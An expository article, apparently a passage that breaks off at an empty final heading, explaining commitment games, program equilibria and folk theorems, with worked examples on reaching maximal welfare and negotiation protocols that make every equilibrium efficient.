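# Commitment games and maximal welfare: what full information makes possible and what costly computation prevents

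## Commitments, welfare and full information

In a commitment game, before acting, each player commits to a rule that will fix their own behaviour and may depend on the rules the others pick. A retailer makes such a commitment when it advertises that it will match any competitor's price. So does a buyer who signs a contract that takes effect only if the seller signs it too. Economists and computer scientists study these games because a player who gives up some freedom can change the other players' incentives, and outcomes that were out of reach may then become stable.

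When John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out game theory in 1944, they assumed that players in a general game would find a way to cooperate and reach an outcome that they could not all improve on. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues explain in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper, that this assumption needs a defence because the stable outcomes can be bad for everybody if each player simply responds as well as possible to the others. Repetition can sustain cooperation, because patient players who meet repeatedly can punish a breach. Binding commitments may sustain it even in a game that people play only once, depending on what the players know and how much computation they need to work out the rest.

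### One game and its outcomes

A game in normal form consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously. If they randomise, they evaluate outcomes by expected payoff, the average weighted by probability. The following is the base game, the game before anybody adds commitments, whose actions ultimately determine the payoffs. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

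| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1: D | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

A story from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* fits the table. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use (C, for cooperate) or keep it closed (D, for defect). Suppose player 1 has a large backlog of work, so he gains 10 from using player 2's space while keeping his own closed, whereas player 2 gains only 4 in the same position.

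Player 1 earns more from defecting (D) than from cooperating (C) whatever player 2 does, getting 10 instead of 3 if player 2 cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if player 2 defects. Player 2 also earns more from D, getting 4 instead of 3 if player 1 cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if player 1 defects. D therefore strictly dominates C for both players, which makes the game an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma.

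A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player gains by deviating alone. In symbols, $a^*$ is an equilibrium if

$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative action $a_i$, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $-i$ stands for the other player. Since D dominates for both, (D,D) is the only equilibrium here, and each player gets 1.

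An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. (D,D) is not efficient, because both players would prefer (C,C). The other three outcomes are efficient, including (D,C), where player 2 gets nothing, since the definition does not restrict how payoffs are divided between the players.

Welfare is a more demanding measure. It is the sum of the players' payoffs, so it presupposes that a unit of payoff to one player is comparable with a unit to the other. With the payoffs in the table, the largest sum is 10, at (D,C). Dividing all of player 1's payoffs by ten would change nothing strategic: D would still dominate, (D,D) would still be the only equilibrium, and the same cells would be efficient. But (D,C) would then add up to only 1, and the largest sum would be 4, at (C,D).

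Two more notions say which outcomes the players could reach and which they could be expected to put up with. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some combination of actions, or some lottery over combinations, produces it. On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the feasible payoffs of this game fill the quadrilateral whose corners are the four cells. The minmax value is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible:

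$$v_i = \min_{\sigma_{-i}} \max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}),$$

where $\sigma$ stands for an action or a randomised choice among actions. The worst thing player 2 can do to player 1 is defect, and his best reply then yields 1. If she mixed in any cooperation, he could only gain by it. The same reasoning gives her a minmax value of 1. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minmax value.

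| Outcome | Payoffs | Welfare | Pareto efficient | Individually rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C,C) | 3, 3 | 6 | yes | yes |
| (D,C) | 10, 0 | 10 | yes | no |
| (C,D) | 0, 4 | 4 | yes | no |
| (D,D) | 1, 1 | 2 | no | yes |

So player 2 would never accept the cell with the highest welfare, and the best acceptable cell is (C,C), with a sum of 6. Lotteries can achieve a higher sum. If player 2 always cooperates, while player 1 cooperates with probability 1/3 and otherwise defects, then player 1 expects $\tfrac13 \cdot 3 + \tfrac23 \cdot 10 = 7\tfrac23$ and player 2 expects $\tfrac13 \cdot 3 = 1$, which is her minmax value. The sum, $8\tfrac23$, is the highest that any feasible and individually rational outcome can reach. But this outcome is one-sided, since it leaves player 2 no better off than mutual defection would.

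### Binding oneself, with and without conditions

The simplest commitment is unconditional. A player fixes an action in advance and lets the others see it. Sometimes no more complex commitment is needed. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a game over one indivisible prize, such as custody of a child. If one player insists and the other yields, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both insist or both yield, neither gets anything. If one player can visibly bind herself to insist before the other chooses, the other's best reply is to yield, so she gets 3.

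An unconditional commitment does not help player 1 in the base game. If he commits to C, player 2 plays D and he gets 0. If he commits to D, she also plays D, and the outcome is the same as without commitment. He needs a conditional commitment, which is a promise to cooperate that lapses if she defects.

Conditional commitments can leave the outcome undetermined, though, or be impossible to honour together. Suppose each programmer declares "I will do whatever you do". Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with these declarations, so they don't determine which will occur. If player 1 promises to match player 2 while she promises to do the opposite of him, no pair of actions honours both promises. Kalai and colleagues give a commercial version, in which two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and vow to undercut any competitor by $50. They can't both keep this vow,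 because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

Their remedy is to make a commitment depend on the other player's commitment, and never on the action that results from it. Each advertisement might consist of a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both retailers post $500 and commit to selling for $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450, and the commitments are no longer circular. More generally, let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the players' commitments, where each commitment must specify a definite action against every commitment the other player might choose. A function $R(d_1, d_2)$ then gives the resulting pair of actions, and player $i$ receives $u_i(R(d_1, d_2))$. This is an ordinary game with commitments in place of actions, and its Nash equilibria are defined as usual. A program game is the special case in which the commitments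 are computer programs that receive each other's source code, and a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of such a game.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes software code, the weights of an AI model, company bylaws and government constitutions among the things that could serve as commitments.

Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 and 1960 that a player can gain by binding himself. Nigel Howard studied conditional commitments in 1971 with his metagames, an infinite hierarchy in which players at each level choose responses to the rules one level down. This construction avoided contradictions but found few applications, perhaps, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, because of its complexity. Computer programs offered a simpler approach. Preston McAfee, in an unpublished paper of 1984, and independently J. V. Howard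 (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that a program can recognise a copy of itself and cooperate only with that copy. J. V. Howard wanted to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that a rational player should cooperate because an equally rational opponent will reason their way to the same choice. He assumed that players know each other's algorithms, rather than that they know each other to be rational. As Oesterheld (2022) recounts in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004 went beyond the prisoner's dilemma and proved folk theorems, which characterise all the payoffs that equilibria of a program game can yield. Tennenholtz's theorem covers the individually rational payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently. In 2010 Kalai and colleagues added lotteries that two players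 control jointly, and they left each player free not to commit at all.

### What full information includes

Under full information, every player knows the payoffs, the others' commitments and the context, and can compute what follows from them at no cost. Any one of these four assumptions can fail while the other three hold.

Knowing the payoffs means knowing the other player's as well as one's own. Suppose player 1 gains 10 from defecting alone, but player 2 believes he gains only 4. She will think that (D,C) has a lower total payoff than (C,C) and see no reason to discuss it. Exchanging source code may not correct her mistake, because a program shows what its owner has committed to do, which may reveal little about what he wants.

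The players must also know each other's commitments, and the rules they choose must be able to respond to them. In the standard program game, each program receives the other's exact text, which Duclaux and colleagues call a strong assumption. In practice, people may be able to question an AI model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company built it. Under such partial transparency, a conditional commitment can depend on less information.

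Context means the facts about the situation that determine the payoffs, and so the right action. The two programmers might agree on what open disk space is worth under heavy and light loads, and might have read every line of each other's programs, but still not know whether next week's load will be heavy or light. A commitment to share "when sharing helps" is useful only to the extent that they can tell when it helps. Sometimes the facts determine the answer, but finding it would take more computation than anyone can carry out.

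Readers most easily overlook the assumption that computation takes no time or effort, because so much of game theory makes it without comment. The obvious way to play well against a program whose code one can read is to simulate it, but if the other program also works by simulation, each waits on the other and neither finishes. Howard saw this problem early and concluded that the rules must set a time limit. Tennenholtz avoided it by admitting only programs without loops, which always halt. Even when every program halts, somebody has to find a good deal and a punishment that will deter the other side from breaking it. A player can also have all the information needed to answer a question and still be unable to compute the answer. Kalai and colleagues mention a player who publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. The number itself determines which, but under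 current cryptographic assumptions only the person who built it can tell in practice.

### Three versions of the claim

Full information and the power to commit do not guarantee that rational players will reach maximal welfare. Maximal welfare in the base game is 10, at (D,C), where player 2 gets 0. As long as player 2 can simply defect, whatever player 1 has committed to, she can secure at least 1, so no equilibrium gives her less. Three narrower claims are still worth testing.

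The most modest claim is that some equilibrium of the commitment game reaches the highest welfare among the outcomes that are feasible and individually rational. In the base game that would be a sum of $8\tfrac23$, or 6 if the players cannot randomise. Folk theorems make claims of this kind. They do not guarantee that the players will reach that equilibrium, since the game may have a great many others. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of blank contracts, where a deal takes effect only if both sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two managing this without talking first, but think it fairly likely after a conversation, even a non-binding one.

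A stronger claim is that every equilibrium is efficient. Program games in general do not have this property. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium in non-random actions of the base game remains an equilibrium between programs that ignore their input. If player 1's program defects against everything, player 2 can do no better than submit a program that also defects, so (D,D) remains an equilibrium alongside cooperation. The claim therefore requires special rules about how players make and accept commitments, which some negotiation protocols supply. Even then, an efficient equilibrium need not maximize welfare, since (C,C) is efficient but its payoffs sum to 6, well below $8\tfrac23$.

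The remaining claim is that, with payments, an outcome is efficient only if it gives the largest possible sum of payoffs. Suppose the programmers can commit to transfers of payoff, and nothing is lost in the transfer. They could then play (D,C) and have player 1 give 5 to player 2, which leaves each with 5, compared with 3 each under (C,C). Player 2 could never accept (D,C) without the payment, but with it both players prefer (D,C) to (C,C), so (C,C) is no longer efficient. If every equilibrium were also efficient, the programmers' payoffs would add up to 10 in any equilibrium of this game.

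## How conditional commitments make the best outcome an equilibrium

A conditional promise avoids circularity if it refers to the other player's commitment rather than the resulting action. Tennenholtz found a way to write such promises as programs, using an idea from von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of an early computer. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read and compare with other files. So a player can make his commitment depend on the text of the other player's, and both texts exist before either program runs.

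### The matching program

Suppose both programmers submit this:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Neither program runs the other. Each makes one comparison, character by character, and stops.

Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 1 switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and player 2's program defects. Player 1 then gets 1 if his new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 3. Player 2 also gets at most 1 by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

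Player 1 would get 10 if he defected while player 2 cooperated. He can't do this, because player 2's program cooperates with only one exact text, and that text cooperates with her. Submitting gibberish wouldn't help him either, because Tennenholtz assigns a very low payoff to any player whose program contains a syntax error.

### The folk theorem for programs

The construction works in any game, for any outcome that the players can produce by randomising independently and that gives each of them at least their minmax value. Take two players. They first settle on an agreed outcome $(\hat\sigma_1, \hat\sigma_2)$, where either action may be a randomised one. They also need a punishment for each side. Let $m_2$ be the action with which player 2 holds player 1 to his minmax value, and $m_1$ the action with which he does the same to her. All four actions go into a single text. Each program also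 knows which player submitted it, so one text can prescribe different actions to the two players:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    play my side of the agreed outcome
else:
    play the action that holds the other player to their minmax value
```

If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program plays $m_2$. Whatever action $\sigma_1$ his new program then produces,

$$u_1(\sigma_1, m_2) \;\le\; v_1 \;\le\; u_1(\hat\sigma_1, \hat\sigma_2).$$

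The left-hand inequality holds because $m_2$ is the action that limits his payoff to $v_1$, and the right-hand one holds because the agreed outcome is individually rational. He therefore gains nothing by deviating, and neither does she.

In any program equilibrium, each player gets at least their minmax value. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player in a two-player game has an action, possibly randomised, that guarantees at least this value whatever the opponent does. A player getting less could do better by submitting a program that ignores its input and plays this action, which is D in the base game.

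Together these arguments give Tennenholtz's folk theorem. A combination of payoffs arises in some program equilibrium if and only if it is individually rational and the players can produce it by randomising independently (restated in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). The theorem assumes that every available program always halts.

Tennenholtz notes that this result resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, in which a player who cheats is punished in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but the other players' programs can read the cheater's program and punish him in that same round. The punishment doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to carry it out later, because each player is already bound by their program.

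### The highest sum that player 2 will accept

In the base game player 2 won't accept the sum of 10 at (D,C), and the best acceptable sum is $8\tfrac23$. To see that no acceptable outcome does better, note that every cell of the game satisfies

$$u_1 + \tfrac73 u_2 \le 10.$$

The left side equals 10 at (C,C) and at (D,C), $9\tfrac13$ at (C,D) and $3\tfrac13$ at (D,D). Since the inequality holds in every cell, it also holds on average for every lottery over cells. Subtracting $\tfrac43 u_2$ from both sides gives

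$$u_1 + u_2 \le 10 - \tfrac43 u_2,$$

and since player 2 must get at least 1, the sum can't exceed $8\tfrac23$.

To reach this bound, a lottery must use only the two cells where the inequality holds with equality, (C,C) and (D,C), and must give player 2 a payoff of exactly 1. The only such lottery has player 2 always cooperate and player 1 defect with probability 2/3. Tennenholtz's theorem covers this outcome because only one player randomises. Both players submit the same program, which randomises for player 1 if the two texts match and defects if they don't. Player 1 would prefer to defect every time, but if he changed the probability in his program, it would no longer match player 2's, and hers would defect.

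Player 2 gets 1 whether she keeps this deal or walks away from it. The pair of programs is an equilibrium only because the definition allows a player to be indifferent to deviating. A small concession from player 1 makes her strictly prefer the deal. If player 1 cooperates with probability $q$, he expects $10 - 7q$ and she expects $3q$, for a sum of $10 - 4q$. At $q = 0.4$ they expect 7.2 and 1.2, a total of 8.4, and she would lose 0.2 by deviating. Full cooperation, $q = 1$, reduces the sum to 6, because without transfers player 1 gives up $7/3$ units of payoff for each unit player 2 gains.

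### Lotteries that neither player controls

In some games the players lose a great deal if they can only randomise separately. The usual example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers event A and the other event B.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

A fair coin toss between (A,A) and (B,B) would give each player 2 on average. Suppose instead that player 1 picks A with probability $p$ and player 2 independently picks A with probability $q$. They meet with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Their payoffs add up to 4 when they meet and 0 when they don't, so to average 2 each they would have to meet every time. That happens only if both always pick A or both always pick B, and then one gets 3 and the other 1. The best equal payoffs they can reach by randomising independently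 are 1 each, when each tosses a separate fair coin.

Tennenholtz's theorem therefore falls well short of the even lottery. Kalai and colleagues describe another game with this problem, in which two rivals can each fight or give way. If only one fights, that rival gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. If they randomise independently, the most they can both get on average is $3\tfrac18$, when each fights with probability $\tfrac58$. If they toss a coin to decide who gives way, each gets 5 on average.

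A mediator could toss the coin, but the players can produce the same odds themselves. Each secretly writes down 0 or 1. If the numbers match, both go to A, and if they differ, both go to B. If either player chooses by a fair coin toss, the numbers will match half the time whatever the other writes. So when both choose this way, neither has a reason to choose differently.

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, builds this into programs. Player 1's program contains a string of $n$ random bits, $r_1$, and player 2's contains another, $r_2$. Both also contain a table $f$ that assigns a pair of actions to each possible string. Each program checks that the other's text matches its own apart from the random string. It then combines the two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and looks up the result, $f(r_1 \oplus r_2)$. If either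 string is uniformly random, so is the combination, and the table can turn it into any lottery whose probabilities are multiples of $2^{-n}$. Player 2 can't bias the lottery by having her program read $r_1$, because $r_2$ is already fixed in its text and a program that used $r_1$ in any other way would fail the check.

### Commitment devices and the option to stay out

Kalai and colleagues use the same technique to prove a folk theorem with joint lotteries for every finite two-player game. They call their commitments "devices", which need not be software, and each device responds only to the other player's device.

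In the proof, a device has three parts, $(x, r, s)$. The label $x$ names a lottery over pairs of actions, $r$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $s$ is a fallback action. If both players name the same lottery, the fractional part of $r_1 + r_2$ picks the outcome from it. If they name different lotteries, each plays their own fallback. In equilibrium, both name the agreed lottery and draw $r$ uniformly, and each draws $s$ from the randomised action that holds the other to the minmax value. A player who names a different lottery faces the other's fallback and can expect no more than that value. A player who names the agreed lottery but chooses $r$ differently does not change the odds of any outcome, because the other player's $r$ is still uniform.

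Every individually rational lottery over outcomes is therefore an equilibrium of this one commitment game. One of those lotteries has the highest sum of payoffs, so for every finite two-player game, some equilibrium of the commitment game reaches the highest welfare that both players can accept.

The space contains infinitely many devices, but a finite version with probabilities in steps of $1/n$ can approximate the result. Kalai and colleagues show that, for games with rational payoffs, finitely many devices can cover all the acceptable payoffs exactly only if those payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, a condition few games meet.

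Unlike Tennenholtz's programs, which can randomise, each of these devices must return a definite action. The devices can still produce joint lotteries because players may randomise over them, whereas Tennenholtz considers only equilibria in which each player picks one program for certain. Fortnow remarks that the same technique would extend Tennenholtz's result to joint lotteries if players could randomise over programs.

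Kalai and colleagues also require the commitments to be voluntary. For each action in the base game, a player must have a neutral device that plays it regardless of what the other player does, and the other player's device must not be able to condition on which neutral device he chose. This secrecy protects a player who declines to commit. In the Battle of the Sexes, player 1 can secure an average of 3/4 by going to A one time in four and to B otherwise, but only if player 2's device can't condition on his draw. If she goes to A, he gets 3 a quarter of the time, and if she goes to B, he gets 1 three quarters of the time.

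Programs in Fortnow's model must be deterministic. When one player deviates, the other's program runs the deviator's program to find out which action it will take, then picks the reply that is worst for the deviator. In the Battle of the Sexes, that means always going to the other event, so the deviator gets 0. Harsher punishments support more equilibria, but each additional equilibrium gives at least one player less than the 3/4 they could have secured by staying out in secret.

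A voluntary device space can be simple. Suppose two people settling a divorce face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. Each can also appear without a lawyer and choose either action. Hiring the flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative whatever the other side does, and sometimes it is better. This is more than an equilibrium requires, and it depends on there being so few devices. In a rich program game, no program is best against every opponent, because for any program somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with a different one.

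### Three or more players

Tennenholtz's construction extends to any number of players. The common text lists, for each player, the actions the others use to hold that player to the minmax value. Each program compares the other players' texts with its own, in order. At the first mismatch, it plays its part in punishing the player whose text differs. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome.

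A three-player game from Cooper and colleagues shows why the programs must identify the deviator. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect on payoffs, or take 3 from one of the other two and hand it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 defects, her payoff depends on who punishes her:

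| Response to player 2's defection | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 11 |
| Only player 3 punishes, by defecting | 8 |
| Only player 1 punishes, by taking 3 from her | 8 |
| Both punish | 5 |

Only the joint punishment brings player 2 below 6. Player 1 must also take the 3 from the right person, since taking it from player 3 would reward player 2. Player 1 can tell whom to punish by comparing the texts of the commitments.

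With several punishers, it also matters whether they can coordinate their randomising. Suppose player 3 has a job to run on one of two servers. Players 1 and 2 each block one server, and the job fails only if they both block the one he picks. He gets 1 if the job runs and 0 if it fails. If players 1 and 2 toss separate fair coins, they both block his server one time in four, so he gets 3/4 on average, the lowest they can hold him to by randomising independently. If they toss a single coin and always block the same server, he gets only 1/2. Tennenholtz defines the minmax value with independent punishers. Kalai and colleagues prove their theorem for two players but say that the technique extends to more, with the punishers using a joint lottery to correlate their actions. Correlation can lower the threat point, which again enlarges the set of equilibria, and here player 3 may have to accept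 a deal worth as little as 1/2.

The theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by deviating alone, but two players may still gain by deviating together. In the game of Cooper and colleagues, suppose players 2 and 3 both drop the common text. Player 1's program checks player 2's text first, finds a mismatch, and takes 3 from player 2 to give to player 3. If player 2 defects for certain and player 3 defects with probability 1/3, player 2 expects 7 and player 3 expects $7\tfrac23$. Both get more than the 6 they would get from full cooperation, while player 1 ends up with 2. Kalai and colleagues mention related work by Monderer and Tennenholtz from 2006 on strong equilibria, which no group of players can profitably leave together.

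### Poor equilibria remain

The folk theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium between programs that ignore their input, and Duclaux and colleagues' argument for this extends to randomised equilibria of a base game if programs can randomise.

There are also equilibria with very little cooperation. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates with probability 1/10 if the two programs' texts match and defects if they don't. Player 1's expected payoff is 1.74 and player 2's is 1.20. Each would get at most 1 by deviating, so neither does, though both would be far better off if the program always cooperated when the texts match.

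In the base game, no equilibrium of the program game can be worse for either player than mutual defection, which gives each their minmax value of 1. In other games, conditional commitments can create equilibria that are worse for both players than the outcome without commitments. For example, suppose two neighbours share a drain, and each can clear their own end, which gains them 1 and gives the other 3. Clearing is dominant, so without commitments both do it and each gets 4. Now suppose both submit the same program, which clears the drain with probability 1/2 if the two programs' texts match and never if they differ. Each neighbour then expects 2, half of what they would get without commitments. A neighbour who switches to a different program loses the other's help and gets at most 1. It is hard to imagine anyone proposing such a program, but it is an equilibrium for both to submit it because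 neither would gain by changing programs alone.

Even players who agree that they want an efficient outcome may disagree about which one. In the base game, player 1's favourite text gives him $7\tfrac23$ and player 2 only 1. Player 2's favourite has him always cooperate while she defects two times in three, which gives him 1 and her $3\tfrac23$. If each submits their own favourite, the texts don't match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. Neither would gain by switching to the other's text, which would also give them exactly 1, so this standoff is also an equilibrium. If their demands were less extreme, each would gain by giving in, but would prefer that the other did.

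In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld said that researchers in the field usually look for good equilibria, Pareto-optimal if possible, even though their formal solution concept is plain Nash equilibrium. Two people who can talk beforehand may agree to submit the same program. People who write their programs separately may fail to match even when they want the same outcome, because one adds a space, or writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Programs that respond to each other's behaviour instead of their exact text can remove that obstacle, but the players still have to settle on a deal. Kalai and colleagues suggest designing narrower sets of commitments whose equilibria are all efficient, and certain rules for negotiating commitments achieve this.

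## When every equilibrium is efficient

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in program games because the players submit their programs at the same time. Making them negotiate in turn can remove this equilibrium, because a player who has just seen a good offer has a reason to accept it.

### Packages that anyone can veto

China went through eighteen rounds of negotiation before it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, a draft he labels preliminary and incomplete, asks whether repeated rounds serve a strategic purpose. He imagines a planner who wants an efficient outcome but doesn't know which game the players face. The planner can only set the rules for making commitments and enforce the ones the players agree on. There are at most $K$ rounds, which work as follows:

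1. In a fixed order, each player publicly announces the strategy they are willing to commit to.
2. In the same order, each player publicly accepts or rejects the whole package.
3. If everyone accepts, the package binds them all. A single rejection cancels it, and the next round begins.
4. If all $K$ rounds fail, the players play the game without commitments.

The planner enforces an agreed package with a penalty that each player likes less than any outcome of the game. A very large fine on everybody is one example.

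One round is enough in the base game, where the programmers get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Suppose player 1 offers to cooperate. If player 2 also offers to cooperate, both accept, since 3 is better than the 1 they would get if talks failed. If she offers to defect, he rejects the package because it would leave him with 0. So she offers to cooperate. If he had offered to defect, she would have rejected any package that left her with 0, and he would have ended up with 1. So he offers to cooperate, and each gets 3. Neither offer needs a condition, because player 1's offer lapses if he votes against the package after seeing player 2's offer.

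This reasoning relies on subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. This excludes threats that a player would not carry out. Both players rejecting every package could still be a Nash equilibrium, since neither can pass one alone. Subgame perfection rules this out because the last voter would accept a package that gives her 3 once player 1 has accepted it.

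Some games need more rounds. Suppose player 1 decides how much to invest in a joint project, and player 2 then decides how to divide the proceeds. Payoff pairs list player 1's payoff first.

| Player 1 invests | Player 2 then chooses among |
|---|---|
| a lot | (5, 5), (2, 6), (0, 7) |
| a little | (3, 3), (−1, 4) |
| nothing | (1, 1) |

Without commitments, player 2 takes as much as she can, so player 1 invests nothing and each gets 1. With one round of negotiation, player 1 will accept any package that gives him more than 1. If he offers to invest a lot, she proposes the division that gives him 2 and her 6, and he accepts. If he offers to invest a little, she has to propose the division that gives each of them 3, because he would reject a division that gave him −1. He does better with the small investment, so he offers that and each gets 3.

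Adding a second round makes refusal more valuable, because a player who rejects the first package can expect 3 from the second round. If player 1 offers to invest a lot, he would now reject a division that gave him only 2, so player 2 proposes (5, 5).

Xiong's general proof has the same structure. Let $x^K$ be the players' equilibrium payoffs when $K$ rounds remain. Any player can reject the first package and get their payoff in $x^{K-1}$, so nobody's payoff falls when the planner adds a round. Suppose $x^{K-1}$ is inefficient, so that some package $s$ would make everyone better off. If all the players have proposed their parts of $s$, the last voter accepts it, and so do the earlier voters, who foresee this. The last proposer can secure a gain by completing $s$. She may prefer to propose something else, but the others will veto anything that gives them less than $x^{K-1}$. The player before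 her can also secure a gain by proposing his part of $s$, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier proposer. Each added round thus makes everyone strictly better off until the outcome is efficient. Xiong assumes a finite number of possible outcomes, so this process must end, and one more round than the number of outcomes is always enough.

The proof needs a condition called genericity. If one player is indifferent between two outcomes, all the others must be indifferent between them too:

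$$u_i(o) = u_i(o') \;\Rightarrow\; u_j(o) = u_j(o') \quad \text{for every player } j.$$

Suppose mutual cooperation in the base game gave player 2 only 1, the same as mutual defection. She would lose nothing by rejecting it, and in some equilibrium she would reject it, even though player 1 would lose 2. Without genericity, Xiong can prove only that some subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient. The lottery that brings the base game's sum to $8\tfrac23$ has the same problem, because it also gives player 2 exactly 1.

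Xiong's main theorem covers games in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The base game has simultaneous moves, but the argument still works because defection is dominant and failed talks can end in only one way. For games with hidden or simultaneous moves in general, Xiong has to change the rules to make every equilibrium efficient. Under the new rules, the planner imposes the penalty on everybody if the last round fails, even if nobody has broken a promise. Players will then accept almost anything in that round, and the protocol no longer guarantees them what they would have got without it.

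### Commitments to one decision at a time

*Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) gives the mediator less to do. The mediator knows who moves when, but not the payoffs. Before play begins, the mediator goes through the game's decisions in some order and asks the player who makes each one whether they want to commit to an action. These commitments are public and irreversible, and the players never vote on a package.

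In one of their examples, two coalition parties vote on two laws in turn. Party 1 badly wants the second law and slightly prefers the first to fail, while party 2 badly wants the first and slightly prefers the second to fail. Without commitments, both laws fail. If party 2 can commit to supporting the second law once party 1 has supported the first, party 1 has a reason to support the first, and both pass. The commitment fixes only one action at one point in the game, but it works like a conditional promise because play reaches that point only if party 1 cooperates.

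In that game, any order of asking gives the efficient outcome. Other games are less forgiving. Suppose player 1 chooses left or right, and player 2 sees his choice and responds:

| Player 1 chooses | Player 2 then chooses between |
|---|---|
| left | (1, 4), (3, 3) |
| right | (0, 0), (2, 2) |

Without commitments, player 1 goes right and each player gets 2, although both could have had 3. The result is the same if the mediator asks player 1 first. He fears that player 2 will commit to the first option in both rows, which would leave him choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0, so he commits to going right before she can.

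Arieli and colleagues prove that, for any generic two-player game, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient if the mediator asks about each decision immediately after all the decisions that could follow it. Computer scientists call this order depth-first. In the example, the mediator asks player 2 about both her choices before asking player 1. She commits to the first option in each row, he goes left, and the outcome is (1, 4). This is efficient, but player 1 gets less than he would if nobody could commit. In this game he does better under Xiong's protocol, because he can veto and collect 2, so player 2 has to offer (3, 3).

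With four players, the order of asking may not be able to prevent an inefficient outcome. Arieli and colleagues give this example, with payoffs listed in the order of the players' numbers:

| If play has gone | then | chooses between |
|---|---|---|
| player 1: left | player 3 | (3, 3, 3, 3), (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| player 1: right, player 2: left | player 4 | (4, 4, −3, 4), (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| player 1: right, player 2: right | player 3 | (−1, −1, −1, −1), (2, 5, −2, −2) |

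Player 3 wants to avoid the −3 in the second row. His only threat is to commit to (2, 5, −2, −2) in the third row, which would hurt player 4 as well as himself. Suppose the mediator first asks him about the top row and he commits to 3 for everyone. Player 1 would then never go right to get 2, so player 4 can ignore the threat. Player 4 commits to (4, 4, −3, 4), player 2 commits to going left, and player 3 loses 3. If player 3 instead commits to 1 for everyone, player 1 would rather have the 2, and the threat works. Player 4 commits to zeros, player 1 goes left, and everyone gets 1, which is 2 less than player 3 could have given them in the top row.

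Changing the order doesn't solve the general problem. Arieli and colleagues construct a larger four-player game in which every order fails for some payoffs. They leave the three-player case open. But depth-first orders work for any number of players in what they call quitting games, where each player in turn either ends the game or passes the decision on.

Xiong's protocol has no such limit on the number of players. In the four-player example, player 3 could offer 3 for everyone as part of a package in which player 1 commits to going left. If player 1 offered something else, player 3 could reject the package, which would also cancel his own offer.

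The timing of commitments matters with two players as well. Suppose player 1 can stop for (1, 1) or continue, player 2 can then stop for (0, 3) or continue, and player 1 finally chooses between (3, 0) and (2, 2). If the mediator takes commitments starting with the last decision, player 1 commits to (2, 2), player 2 commits to continuing, and each gets 2. If both must commit at the same moment, Arieli and colleagues find that every equilibrium gives (1, 1). If player 2 promises to continue, player 1 does better to keep (3, 0) available than to promise (2, 2). That would leave player 2 with nothing, so she doesn't promise to continue. Without that promise, she would take 3 if player 1 continued, so he stops at once.

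Letting players commit unconditionally to sets of actions doesn't remove the problem either. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) let two players rule out some of their own actions before play and found that the outcomes the players can sustain are typically inefficient. In the base game, a player who can still defect will do so, even if the other has given up defection, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

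### When groups can change their commitments together

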